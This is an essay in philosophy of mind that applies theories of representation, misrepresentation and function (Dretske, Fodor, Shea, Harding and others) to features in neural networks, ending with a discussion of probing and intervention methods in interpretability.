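Premise 1 also concerns the past. Balthazar imagines a species whose visual system could keep colours steady under changing light, but whose ancestors always lived in the same light. The same proximal pattern was therefore present every time the system did something useful, which makes it as much a normal cause as the colour. Similarly, a network that saw dogs only from the front during training might also recognise them from the side, but its dog unit would still have frontal patterns among its normal causes. So two units that respond identically today could differ in content because one network was trained on more varied photographs. Balthazar considers this a minor problem that Schulte could fix or accept.

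### Why not a disjunction of inputs?

Even if the inputs share no simple property, each is on the list of patterns that produce the state. Schulte uses the naturalness condition to rule out this list as the state's content. Garson agrees with the result but finds the condition ad hoc, because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content.

Balthazar doubts that naturalness even favours the distal cause. Many surfaces have their colour because their electrons absorb only light whose energy matches the gap between two energy levels. This match is also a relation, and it isn't obviously more natural than being the brightest region in view. We could instead take the distal cause to be the surface's overall disposition to reflect light, but many different physical structures can produce the same disposition, so it starts to look disjunctive too.

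The category "dog" probably explains more than colour categories do. If we know that something is a dog, we can predict a great deal about its anatomy and behaviour, whereas we can predict little outside the network from knowing that an image activates a certain unit. This favours the distal reading because the category explains so much, not because it can be described with fewer alternatives.

Garson also objects that Schulte has no reason to require a constancy mechanism. Constancies normally operate within one sense, but a rat could have a single state for rattlesnakes that sight, sound or touch can each produce. Schulte's argument applies equally well to that state, so it supports Dretske's broader condition. Garson compares this to taking an argument that knowledge requires true belief and using it to conclude that knowledge requires justified true belief. Schulte could reply that the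 theory is only about sensory perception, but Garson thinks a more general theory is better if it works. The broader condition would also cover a unit that fires both for photographs of dogs and for the written word "dog", which no ordinary perceptual constancy connects.

Dretske's own answer to the disjunction relies on learning. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn that a certain smell also goes with them. At any one time, only a finite list of cues can produce its snake state, but the list can keep growing. Dretske argued that if the state has a content that stays the same over time, that content can be the snake but not the list.

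Garson thinks this needs a correction, because it seems to leave the rat with two contents, one that changes and one that doesn't. In Garson's version, content follows function, and the species' mechanism has the function of responding to whatever cues the rat's learning recruits, not to any particular list. This rules out a fixed list as the content, but it doesn't establish that the content is about snakes. For that, Garson also needs the fact that the rat recruits these cues because they occur with snakes. Slater is more sceptical, and argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and to unchanging content fails to make misrepresentation possible.

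In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative is unworkable because it faces an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". The first could arise if some animals can perceive distal objects but cannot recruit new cues for them. The second could arise if learning changes a mechanism's function as well as what it responds to, since the content might then change as the list of cues grows.

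### Fixed weights and finite inputs

A trained network with fixed weights seems to lack the open-endedness that Dretske's answer needs. A useful comparison is a device that Dretske (1981) describes in *Sensation and Perception*. A speedometer registers a car's speed from 0 to 99 mph, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones. Any speed from 25 to 49 produces the third tone, so the device discards the differences between those 25 inputs. But it can't learn, so it could never come to reserve the third tone for speeds between 30 and 35, for example, even though the speedometer registers them.

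An image classifier in use is like the converter but has far more possible inputs. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, but it is finite, and anyone with the weights can compute the dog unit's response to any one of them. There is therefore an exact set of images, $D$, that activate the unit, and this set cannot gain members while the weights stay fixed.

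During training, however, images join and leave $D$ whenever the weights change. This is the closest thing that the network has to the rat's recruitment of new cues. If the unit's content stays the same through the later stages of training, it can't be membership of $D$, for the same reason that the rat's content can't be its current list. The same goes for any content that two separately trained networks share, since their units will almost never fire for exactly the same images. Somebody could insist that every network has its own content and that it changes with every update. But then researchers who find "the same feature" in two models would always be wrong about its content, which is a high price to pay for a proximal reading. (Membership of $D$ also leaves no room for the unit to make a mistake.)

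It would also be strange if the unit lost its content when training stopped, because nothing in the unit changes at that moment. A defender of Dretske will therefore probably say that the training history determines the content and that the finished network keeps it.

Language models complicate the comparison because they can acquire new cues without any change in their weights. Suppose a prompt introduces "blicket" as a word for dogs, and the model's dog feature then fires on "blicket". The feature has a new cue, at least for the rest of that conversation. But whether a system's cues are open-ended depends partly on what we count as a single input. If we count the whole prompt, the weights already determined the model's response to it. Similarly, if a rat's brain is deterministic, its response is already determined once we count everything that has ever happened to it as one input.

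However, a defender of proximal content can replace $D$ with a better candidate, "this image is of the sort that dogs usually produce", which could stay the same throughout training and across networks. This content gives Dretske part of what he wanted, because it identifies the images by their relation to dogs. But it differs from "a dog was in front of the camera", since it can be true of a synthetic picture. The argument from constancy thus gives a good reason to mention dogs when we describe what the unit responds to, but a weaker reason to say that the unit represents them.

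### From shapes to kinds

Even if the argument shows that the unit represents something outside the image, it may not show that the unit represents dogs. An animal's visible shape and coat are more immediate causes of the activation than its being a dog. Schulte's immediacy condition therefore implies that the unit represents something with a dog-like appearance, just as the toad's state represents a red speck. On this reading, the unit has external content, but it would also represent a sufficiently lifelike plush toy accurately.

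Garson's last objection to Schulte is that this isn't a distality problem, because we have already agreed that the toad's state is about the insect and are only asking whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. That seems right, so constancy might show that the dog unit is about the thing in front of the camera without showing that the unit classifies it as a dog rather than by, say, its fur.

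The constancies that Adams and Maher discuss in explaining Burge concern attributes such as size, shape, colour, distance and loudness. They also quote a broader definition by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who takes constancy to be simply stability of perceptual response across varying conditions. That definition would cover kinds, but the standard constancies have a structure that kinds lack. An object's height $h$, for example, depends on its distance $d$ and the angle $\theta$ that it takes up in the visual field:

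$$h = 2d\tan(\theta/2).$$

A visual system that can estimate an object's distance can therefore use the visual angle to work out its height. If it can estimate the lighting, it can also use the light reaching the eye to work out what share of light a surface reflects. No such law connects "dog" and a pose to an image, because a chihuahua and a Great Dane in the same pose look very different.

Recognising dogs involves following one animal's shape as it turns, which is ordinary shape constancy, and also grouping animals of different shapes together. If the dog unit took its input from features that had shape constancy, it could inherit external content from them and would then be grouping things in the world. But a network might also get from image patterns to "dog" without computing any object's shape. InceptionV1's dog-head detector gives Burge's side little support, because it combines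 a left-facing pathway with a right-facing one, which comes close to a literal disjunction of two views.

### Whether constancy is enough for accuracy

Adams and Maher doubt that a constancy mechanism is enough to make a state accurate or inaccurate. They compare it with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can go wrong by occurring when the temperature hasn't dropped, but Burge wouldn't say that it represents anything. The main difference is that shivering indicates a condition of the body, while size constancy indicates something further away, and they see no reason why distance should matter. Burge compares separating the distal from the proximal to separating reality from appearance, but Adams and Maher reply that a retinal image is just as real as a table.

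They also deny that variation in the proximal input can make the difference. A sphere's image doesn't vary with the angle of view, yet nobody thinks that we can perceptually represent cubes but not spheres. They admit that this example isn't decisive, and the sphere's image still changes in size as the viewer moves closer. But the example gives some reason to doubt that premise 1 is a condition for representation, since a thing that always looked the same would seem no harder to represent than one whose appearance varied.

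Their other objection is that constancy mechanisms can't adjust themselves in response to their errors. They think a system has accuracy conditions of its own only if it can do this. A person who should stop talking can notice this and stop, but a window that should be shut needs someone else to shut it. Constancy mechanisms make systematic errors. For instance, they often misjudge size because the size of the retinal image still influences the result. Since the mechanisms can't change their behaviour in response, Adams and Maher conclude that their accuracy conditions come from something else.

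A network with fixed weights also fails this test, because its mistakes don't change its weights. During training, mistakes do change the weights, but a separate program makes the changes, often using labels that people supplied. An example from Adams and Maher suggests that correction from outside may be enough. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different threats, and there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarms. Adams and Maher think the monkeys' visual experiences might therefore count as genuine representations, with the social group providing the correction. The relationship between a network and the people who train it is similar, at least until training ends.

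### Constancy in vision-language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the answers of 155 models that take both images and text show constancy. For example, a round plate seen at an angle produces an elliptical image, but a model with shape constancy should still treat the plate as round. Most of the test material was photographs and videos, with some items from classic psychology experiments. The paper gives the number of experiments as both 236 and 253.

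Average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Individual models ranged from below 20% for some small open models to above 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. A tenfold increase in parameter count was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points overall. Parameter count accounted for 31% of the differences between models in size constancy, but only about 10% in colour constancy and 11% in shape constancy. Because larger models did better and the sample included many small ones, the averages are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

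Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, a genuine invariance to physical changes, or only "correlational" constancy, which results from having seen enough similar data. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, because a model that has read that plates are round could answer correctly without working out the plate's shape from the image. The answer also comes from the whole model, and Jang and colleagues found that a network can give stable answers without having stable units. A high score therefore doesn't show that any particular feature has constancy, let alone what that feature means.

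Researchers could test a feature directly by recording its activation while varying an object's real size and the size of its image separately, much as biologists did with frogs. If the activation followed real size, the feature itself would show size constancy. But the network would still have to estimate real size from cues in the pixels, such as perspective and shading, so misleading cues could make a small object produce the activation that normally goes with a large one. That activation would be a mistake only if the feature represents real size rather than the pattern of cues, and the recordings alone can't show which it represents.

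## Error: what would make a feature's response a mistake

Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to cats, and a photograph of a raccoon at dusk activates it just as strongly. Most people would call this response a mistake. We could also call it correct and say that the unit represents "cat, or raccoon seen this way", since it would respond the same way to any similar photograph.

A state that counted as true whatever the weather would not be about the weather, so content requires the possibility of error. Dretske pointed out that indication cannot be false. Smoke, for example, indicates fire only if there is a fire. A theory that bases content on indication or correlation must therefore explain the possibility of error in some other way.

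### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if it is always caused by cats. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a small fox causes Joan's belief that there is a cat. The theory implies that beliefs of this type never meant "cat" and must mean something like "cat or small fox", which makes Joan right. The cause of any other apparent error would become part of the content in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

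A high correlation between a unit's activity and a category isn't enough to show which responses are mistakes. Suppose a unit fires for all 1,000 cats in a test set and for 50 of the 1,000 raccoons, the ones photographed at dusk. The description "cat" fits the unit's behaviour on 1,950 of the 2,000 images, but "cat, or raccoon at dusk" fits on all of them. Adding the errors to the description always improves the fit, so if we define the unit's content as its best correlate, none of its responses will count as mistakes.

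We could instead say that the unit represents only what activates it under normal conditions, such as daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Fodor's replies. Even if only cats activate the unit in daylight, it might mean "cat in daylight". If it does mean "cat" in daylight, we still need a reason to think it means the same at dusk, when raccoons activate it too. A theory must also exclude both the raccoons and proximal causes, such as the pixels, at once. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this double task "the hard problem" for purely probabilistic causal theories.

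### Errors that look like double meanings

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen explain how misrepresentation makes interpretability harder. Wentworth imagines an image network that removes noise from pictures and has an activation vector for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates the horse vector and turns the picture into one of a horse. Researchers often search for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved. The real horse vector fails that test whenever the network is wrong about horses, so it looks polysemantic, as if it had several unrelated meanings.

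Whether a feature's response is a mistake could matter in an audit. Suppose a feature for dangerous requests fires on a harmless chemistry question. The response could be an error, in which case the model has misrepresented the question as dangerous. But if the feature also represents chemistry homework, the model may have represented the question correctly.

Readers of the dialogue raised further possibilities. The sparse autoencoder may be at fault, since its "cat" unit could fire on raccoons when the model's own cat detector does not. Or the detector may respond to raccoons while later layers correct for it, so the model's output is still right. Another reader thought that alignment researchers needn't care whether the response is a mistake, because they want to know what a feature does, and a list of everything that activates it would tell them. That is reasonable for inputs already tested,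 but further training on correctly labelled raccoons should remove the response if it is a mistake and not if it is a second meaning that the network relies on.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that raccoons activate a cat state only because cats do. A state means "cat" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, that link depends on the link from cats, and the link from cats doesn't depend on it in return.
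3. The dependence holds at a given moment, not just as a matter of history.

We can test this on a network because we can change its weights. Suppose a unit fires when its input exceeds a threshold of 1, and the raccoon produces an input of 2 and a typical cat 6. If we raise the threshold to 4, the cat still activates the unit but the raccoon no longer does. If we raise it to 8, neither does. The unit seems to mean "cat", because we can break the raccoon link without breaking the cat link, but not the reverse.

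But a synthetic image designed to excite the unit might produce an input of 20. With the threshold at 8, this image still activates the unit although cats do not, so by the same test the cat link depends on the link from the synthetic pattern, and the unit would mean the pattern. We could also break the cat link by changing how cats look without changing the weights, and the raccoon would still activate the unit. Fodor discussed a version of this problem, in which a state seems to mean the sensory projection of a dog instead of the dog.

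The raccoon link depends on cats historically, since training on cats produced the unit, but the third condition rightly excludes that kind of dependence. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation doesn't mean "food". Direct interventions are another problem. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in 1994 that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state without the state's usual causes. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent whenever they set a feature's activation by hand.

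### Error as failure of function

Petersen observes that we call the classifier wrong about a raccoon only because we have a standard in mind for it. Proponents of teleosemantics look for a standard in the system's own history. The function of hearts is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection favoured them for pumping. A stopped heart still has this function, so we can say it has failed. Dretske applied the same idea to content, arguing that a state whose function is to indicate cats misrepresents when it occurs and there is no cat.

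Teleosemanticists disagree about which function determines a state's content. Ruth Millikan looks at the "consumer", the system that uses the state. The content is the condition that helps explain the past successes that led to the consumer's survival. A frog's prey-catching system succeeded by getting food, so the frog's state means "food here", and a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet is mistaken. Neander looks at what the state has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, and a frog that snaps at the pellet is not mistaken. But a frog with a damaged thalamus that snaps at the experimenter's hand misrepresents the hand.

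Millikan's approach suggests that the cat unit's response to a raccoon is an error if later layers succeeded in the past by using the unit when cats were present. On Neander's approach, it depends on which visible features the unit acquired the function of responding to. If those were pointed ears and whiskers, and the raccoon has them, the response is correct.

Natural selection never acted on the classifier, but Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows functions to have other sources. An outcome can become a function of a system because feedback taught the system to produce it or, in an organism, because the outcome helped that individual survive. The system must also produce the outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Shea's example is a simple machine that moves along a line to a charging point, using an internal register to track its position.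 Reaching that point becomes one of the machine's functions once doing so has helped keep it running or has fixed its destination through learning. If noise disturbs the register and the machine stops somewhere else, it has failed because the register misrepresented its position.

### What training rewards

Landau and Keren suggest that Shea's approach could apply to large models, since these learn from feedback. The mathematics of training shows how it would work for the cat unit. Suppose the classifier only decides between "cat" and "not cat", and gives "cat" the probability $p$. Let $y$ be 1 if the image's label is "cat" and 0 if it isn't. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is $-\ln p$ when $y = 1$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ when $y = 0$. If the unit's activation $a$ feeds directly into the output with a positive weight $v$, then

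$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = v(p - y).$$

A negative value means that a stronger response would have lowered the loss, so training adjusts the weights to strengthen it. Suppose $p$ is 0.7 for both a cat and a raccoon, both correctly labeled. The value is $-0.3v$ for the cat and $+0.7v$ for the raccoon, so training strengthens the response to the cat and weakens the response to the raccoon. The unit responds to cats because doing so lowered the loss, but training had not yet removed its response to the raccoon.

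This helps with an objection that Fodor made to Dretske's early theory, in which a state gets its function during a learning period. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs, graduates, and then takes a fox for a dog. Fodor pointed out that the fox would have had the same effect on the day before graduation, so the student might just as well have learned "dog or fox". Only the teacher's intentions seem to rule this out, and a theory that explains content can't take intentions for granted. In the network, a raccoon would also have activated the unit before training ended, but the loss would have counted against the response. (Fodor also doubted that learning has a definite end. A network's does, at least until somebody trains it further.)

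If the training data contained no raccoons, training never penalized the cat unit for responding to one. A reader of the dialogue makes the same point about cows at night and suggests that function should depend on future rather than past selection, so that a response is a malfunction if it will be selected against. Shea rejects forward-looking functions because almost any outcome could be beneficial in some circumstances, and because future benefits can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Someone who agrees with Shea can still call the response to a raccoon an error, because only responses to cats contributed to the unit's past success.

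### Dogs, photographs of dogs and images labelled "dog"

The formula contains the label $y$ but nothing about animals. If annotators labelled a raccoon "cat", training would strengthen the unit's response to it. So we have to ask what training sets as the standard for a correct response. A unit that responds to dogs has at least three candidate contents, and they differ on which responses to unusual images would be mistakes. Here "photograph of a dog" includes a photograph of a picture of a dog.

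| Image that activates the unit | "A dog was in front of the camera" | "This is a photograph of a dog" | "Annotators label this image 'dog'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote, mislabelled "dog" | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| Dog, mislabelled "wolf" | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Poster of a dog, labelled "dog" | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |

The loss favours the third candidate, since the unit lowers the loss on the coyote and raises it on the dog labelled "wolf". Neander's theory excludes that candidate because labels never cause the activation and are used only afterwards, to calculate the training loss.

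Shea's theory also lets us resist the third candidate, because a system can have the function of producing one thing and represent another in order to do it. In one of Shea's examples, a child claps because it makes a parent smile, but learns not to do it at dinnertime. The function of clapping is to produce the smile, but the child may need to represent dinnertime to clap at the right times. Similarly, the classifier's function might be to match labels while its unit represents dogs, because the presence of dogs explains how the classifier usually matches the labels.

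How well this works depends on the kind of mislabelling. If annotators occasionally click the wrong button, responding to dogs still explains the network's success, and the unit's response to a mislabelled coyote is an error even though it matches the label. But if annotators label every coyote "dog", training rewards the network for responding to both dogs and coyotes, so "dog or coyote" better describes what the unit represents. The first two candidates are harder to separate, because a training set that includes posters of dogs labelled "dog" rewards responses to pictures of dogs as well as to dogs.

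The developers presumably wanted a dog detector, and Shea accepts intentional design as a source of functions. By that standard, the systematic mislabelling is a fault in the data and the response to coyotes is a mistake. However, this standard comes from the developers' intentions, so it can't show that the network has content independently of them.

### A model that only predicts text

For a model trained only to predict the next token, the text supplies the "label". Petersen thinks we can call such a model wrong when it writes that the earth is flat, but that by the standard it was trained on, it is predicting tokens well and isn't misrepresenting anything.

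A model can also give a low probability to the token that comes next without making an error. If writers continue a certain passage with "dog" nine times in ten and with "cat" otherwise, the best possible model gives "cat" a probability of 10%. When "cat" comes next, the loss on that token is high, $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, even though the model gave it the right probability.

Still, a feature in such a model can respond wrongly to a text. Suppose a feature for cats becomes active at "The jaguar wouldn't start that morning" and makes words such as "paws" more likely, but the text goes on to discuss the car's battery. Such activations raise the loss on average, so training works against them for the same reason as in the raccoon case. Under the functional account, we can therefore say that the feature misrepresents the text as being about a cat.

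An error is harder to find when the text is false. Suppose a newspaper reports that a cat has escaped from a zoo, when the animal was a raccoon. The cat feature helps the model predict the rest of the article, and nothing in the article suggests that the animal wasn't a cat. If the feature's content is that the text is about a cat, its response is correct. The response would be mistaken about the animal only if training on words can give a feature content about animals.

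### Does gradient descent select?

In natural selection, variants compete and the successful ones leave more copies. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a single network a little at each step, without a population of rival cat features. If functions require selection in the strict sense, features may not have functions.

Several teleosemanticists already use a looser notion. Garson counts differential retention as selection even without copying, so strengthening some connections in a brain can create functions. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, treats learning as selection among an individual's cognitive and behavioural responses. The function of the selected responses is to produce the effects that made learning favour them. Shea requires only that feedback from an outcome help explain why the system now produces it, and he includes cases where feedback from nearby outcomes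 gradually leads to the right one. This fits gradient descent well. On any of these views, though, surviving training isn't enough. A unit that doesn't affect the loss may survive because nothing changes it, so we need evidence that the feature's response helped lower the loss.

A reader of the dialogue asks whether there is any pressure on individual components. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Gradient descent calculates a separate derivative for every weight, so there is pressure on individual components, but each derivative depends on the rest of the network. If another unit reliably cancels the effect of the cat unit's response to raccoons, that response may not increase the loss, and training will then not remove it. In that case, the functional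 account gives us no reason to call the response a mistake, even if the unit is labelled "cat".

### A network that arose by chance

If content depends on history, two identical systems can differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk like Davidson, but standard teleosemantics implies that none of its thoughts would be about anything. The equivalent for networks is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained classifier's weights. (An ordinary copy of the weights is different, because it inherits the training history.) On this view, only the trained network would have a cat unit whose response to a raccoon could be a mistake, even though every measurement and intervention would give the same result on both networks.

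Papineau replies that a merely possible Swampman threatens teleosemantics no more than imaginary water with a different molecular structure threatens chemistry. The theory is about what representation consists of in the actual world, where complex systems suited to their tasks don't arise by chance. He compares representations to watches, which we could define without mentioning design. But every actual watch has a designer, and anyone who wants to understand how one works will ask what its parts are for.

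Shea accepts that a swamp system, at least a simple one, has no content at first, and argues that this is the right result. Suppose one swamp system robustly catches moving objects, while another robustly lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If neither has a history, nothing makes catching a success and glancing a failure, so there is nothing for correct or incorrect representation to explain. That changes once a system has learned from its environment or survived because of what it does. But a network formed by chance with fixed weights can't learn, so it would still have no content of its own unless somebody trained it further. If somebody used it as a classifier, it could acquire a function from that person's intentions.

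Other philosophers have tried to define functions without history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) objects that this depends on which circumstances we consider. If we use the actual ones, an animal's states lose their content too easily, for example when an injury or a hostile environment stops the animal from benefiting. If we use standard circumstances, we need to say what makes them standard, and the plausible answer appeals to what the system was designed for, which reintroduces history. The same dilemma arises if we say that a feature represents something when responding to it would lower the loss. We then need to say which images the loss is measured on, and the obvious answer is the training set, but the chance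 network never had one.

For interpretability, the historical view has an awkward consequence, which Wentworth draws in the dialogue. Researchers who want to know what a feature represents would have to examine what training optimised it for as well as what it does now. (Wentworth presents this as one workable approach and doesn't endorse it.)

### When a useful response is inaccurate

Burge objects that serving a function and being accurate can diverge, since evolution rewards practical success and not truth. Papineau answers by separating three kinds of case:

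- **False alarms.** Suppose that vervet monkeys give their eagle call at the slightest pretext, so that most calls are false. The calls still have the function of warning about eagles, because only those calls bring any benefit. A tumour detector whose developers penalise misses heavily could be similar. Most of its alarms might be false, but "tumour" would still be the right content.
- **Luck.** A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief about the stream did not do its job. A cat unit could be lucky in the same way if it fires at a raccoon in a photograph that has the label "cat" because of a real cat in the corner.
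- **Useful falsehoods.** Suppose that people with an inflated view of their social standing are more enterprising as a result. Papineau accepts that their belief would then serve a function by being false, but thinks that it also has another function, which is to guide action towards whatever the person wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money needs a true belief about their standing, and this second function determines the content.

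If the unit represents dogs, its response to the coyotes systematically mislabelled as dogs is like a useful falsehood, because the response lowers the loss by being inaccurate. Papineau's answer doesn't apply here, because a classifier trained only on these labels has no other task in which mistaking coyotes for dogs would do harm. We must either give up "dog" as the unit's content or accept that training can reward inaccuracy. Giving up "dog" seems better for a functional theory, though Burge could reply that if we always revise content to fit what was useful, we aren't describing accuracy.

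### Mistakes as bad predictions

One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue rejects any appeal to functions and proposes that a response is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. On this view, when a horse neuron fires at a cow at night, the response is mistaken if the observer confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse. If the observer instead gives brown fur and black-and-white spots a 50% chance each, the neuron may simply mean "horse or cow at night", and the response isn't a mistake.

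We could test this on the raccoon by hiding its tail in an image and having a network that fills in missing parts draw it. If the cat unit makes the network draw a plain tail with high confidence, the unit has caused an error. If the network's predictions are split between a plain tail and a ringed one, "cat or raccoon" seems a fair description of the unit. The experiment doesn't use training history, so it would give the same result for the chance network. It does require that later layers use the unit's output, and researchers disagree about whether such experiments can detect error.

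The proposal is incomplete because predictions also have content, and we can't call a prediction wrong without knowing what it predicts. If a network predicts its next input, such as a hidden patch of pixels or the next token, we can compare the prediction with the actual input. But this comparison only finds errors about pixels and tokens, and a model that faithfully continues the false newspaper report makes none. The comparison isn't available for an ordinary classifier, whose only prediction for the raccoon is the word "cat". Whether that prediction is wrong depends on whether it is about the animal or the annotator's label.

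## Use: whether the network acts on what the feature carries

The hidden-tail experiment works only if later layers use the cat unit's output, and they may not. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which researchers could read linguistic properties off networks with random weights, which had never learned to use those properties. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) therefore argues that high mutual information is not enough for the kind of representation it discusses, and that the system's operations on the state must also be sensitive to what the state is about.

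### Three sets of conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into something that researchers can test. Take a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, where a task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For each input $s$, some part of the system produces an activation vector $h(s)$, and $h(D)$ is the set of all these vectors. Harding suggests that $h(D)$ represents a property $Z$ if it meets three criteria:

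1. Information: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
2. Use: $S$ uses that information to perform $D$.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for an input $s$ in $D$.

Harding took these criteria from widely held views in the philosophy of cognitive science and calls them building blocks for a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. Interpretability researchers have started to adopt them, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) do in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

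Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions. A system's internal state $R$ represents $z$ if $R$ carries information about $z$, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to $z$, and $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient, so a state that fails one might still be a representation.

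Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a model represents a learned concept if it activates for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Freiesleben uses "represents" in the same sense that the variable $m$ represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, and adds that real models usually meet such conditions only approximately.

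### Must a representation be able to err?

Yetman leaves out Harding's third criterion. Harding, like Shea, wants correct representation to help explain success and misrepresentation to help explain failure, and Yetman thinks this ties accuracy too closely to success. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost every time, while someone whose map is right only about the highways could do very well by staying on them. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

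The two maps are good counterexamples to a strict link between accuracy and success, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and both maps meet it. We can't call the second map mostly wrong unless maps can misrepresent. The point about knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because a belief that counts as knowledge could have been false if the world had been different. Harding seems right to keep the criterion, because a state that couldn't be wrong would have no content.

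Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and we would lose that explanation if we could say only that the map represents the streets for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. However, Yetman accepts that whether behaviour is robust depends on the task and the environment. For example, the language model BERT did well on some tests of logical inference by labelling any hypothesis built from a sentence's words as entailed by that sentence, and failed on tests where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

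Harding's relativity makes sense for experiments, because every experiment uses particular inputs and outputs. If a researcher says without qualification that a feature represents dogs, we can treat this as a prediction that the feature will also matter in other tasks involving dogs.

### Testing for information

The usual test for information is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed, run it on labelled inputs, record the activations, train the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest.

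Harding explains what a successful probe establishes. If $L$ is the probe's average loss in bits, then $L$ is at least as large as the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once we know the activations, so

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

Suppose half of the images show dogs, and a probe predicts from the activations whether each image does. If the probe always gives its answer a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time, its average loss is 0.29 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to determine whether an image shows a dog.

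The pixels also carry all of this information, so a powerful enough probe could learn to recognise dogs from them alone. If such a probe succeeds on a layer's activations, the probe may be doing the recognising rather than the network. Probes can also memorise, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control tasks, described by Belinkov, are designed to measure. A control task gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do well only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe that scores 95% on the real task and 55% on the control would have a selectivity of 40 points. A large non-linear probe that scores 97% and 90% would have a selectivity of only 7. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tend to be more selective.

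Even a selective probe can find information that the network ignores. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

A weak probe has the opposite problem, since it may miss information that the network can use. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on transcripts of Othello games. Researchers first looked for the board state in its activations by labelling each square black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes worked. A later team labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe worked. Yetman concludes that a simple probe's success is good evidence that the information is present and exploitable, but that a probe's failure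 is poor evidence that it is absent.

### Testing for use

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. They can remove the information, replace it or amplify it.

The simplest way to remove it is to project out a direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the "dog" direction, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)u,$$

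which sets the activation along $u$ to zero and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. But the information may also be available along other directions. Iterative null space projection deals with this by training a new linear probe after each removal and projecting out its direction too, until no linear probe succeeds. A non-linear probe may still succeed after that, and the procedure can also damage information about other properties.

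Harding therefore requires a proper removal to make every plausible probe for $Z$ less certain and to leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. A probe is plausible if it reads the activations in a way that the later layers could. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If a removal makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time instead, the removal has disturbed something else.

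Replacement gives more specific evidence. A researcher can run the network on a photograph of a dog on a sofa, then on the same photograph with a cat in the dog's place. The researcher then repeats the first run, but with the activations at one layer copied from the second. If the output changes from "dog" to "cat", that layer carries something that affects which animal the network reports. But the two photographs should differ only in the animal, which is hard to arrange outside simple cases. Harding adds that the researcher has to assume the network represented the cat correctly in the second run.

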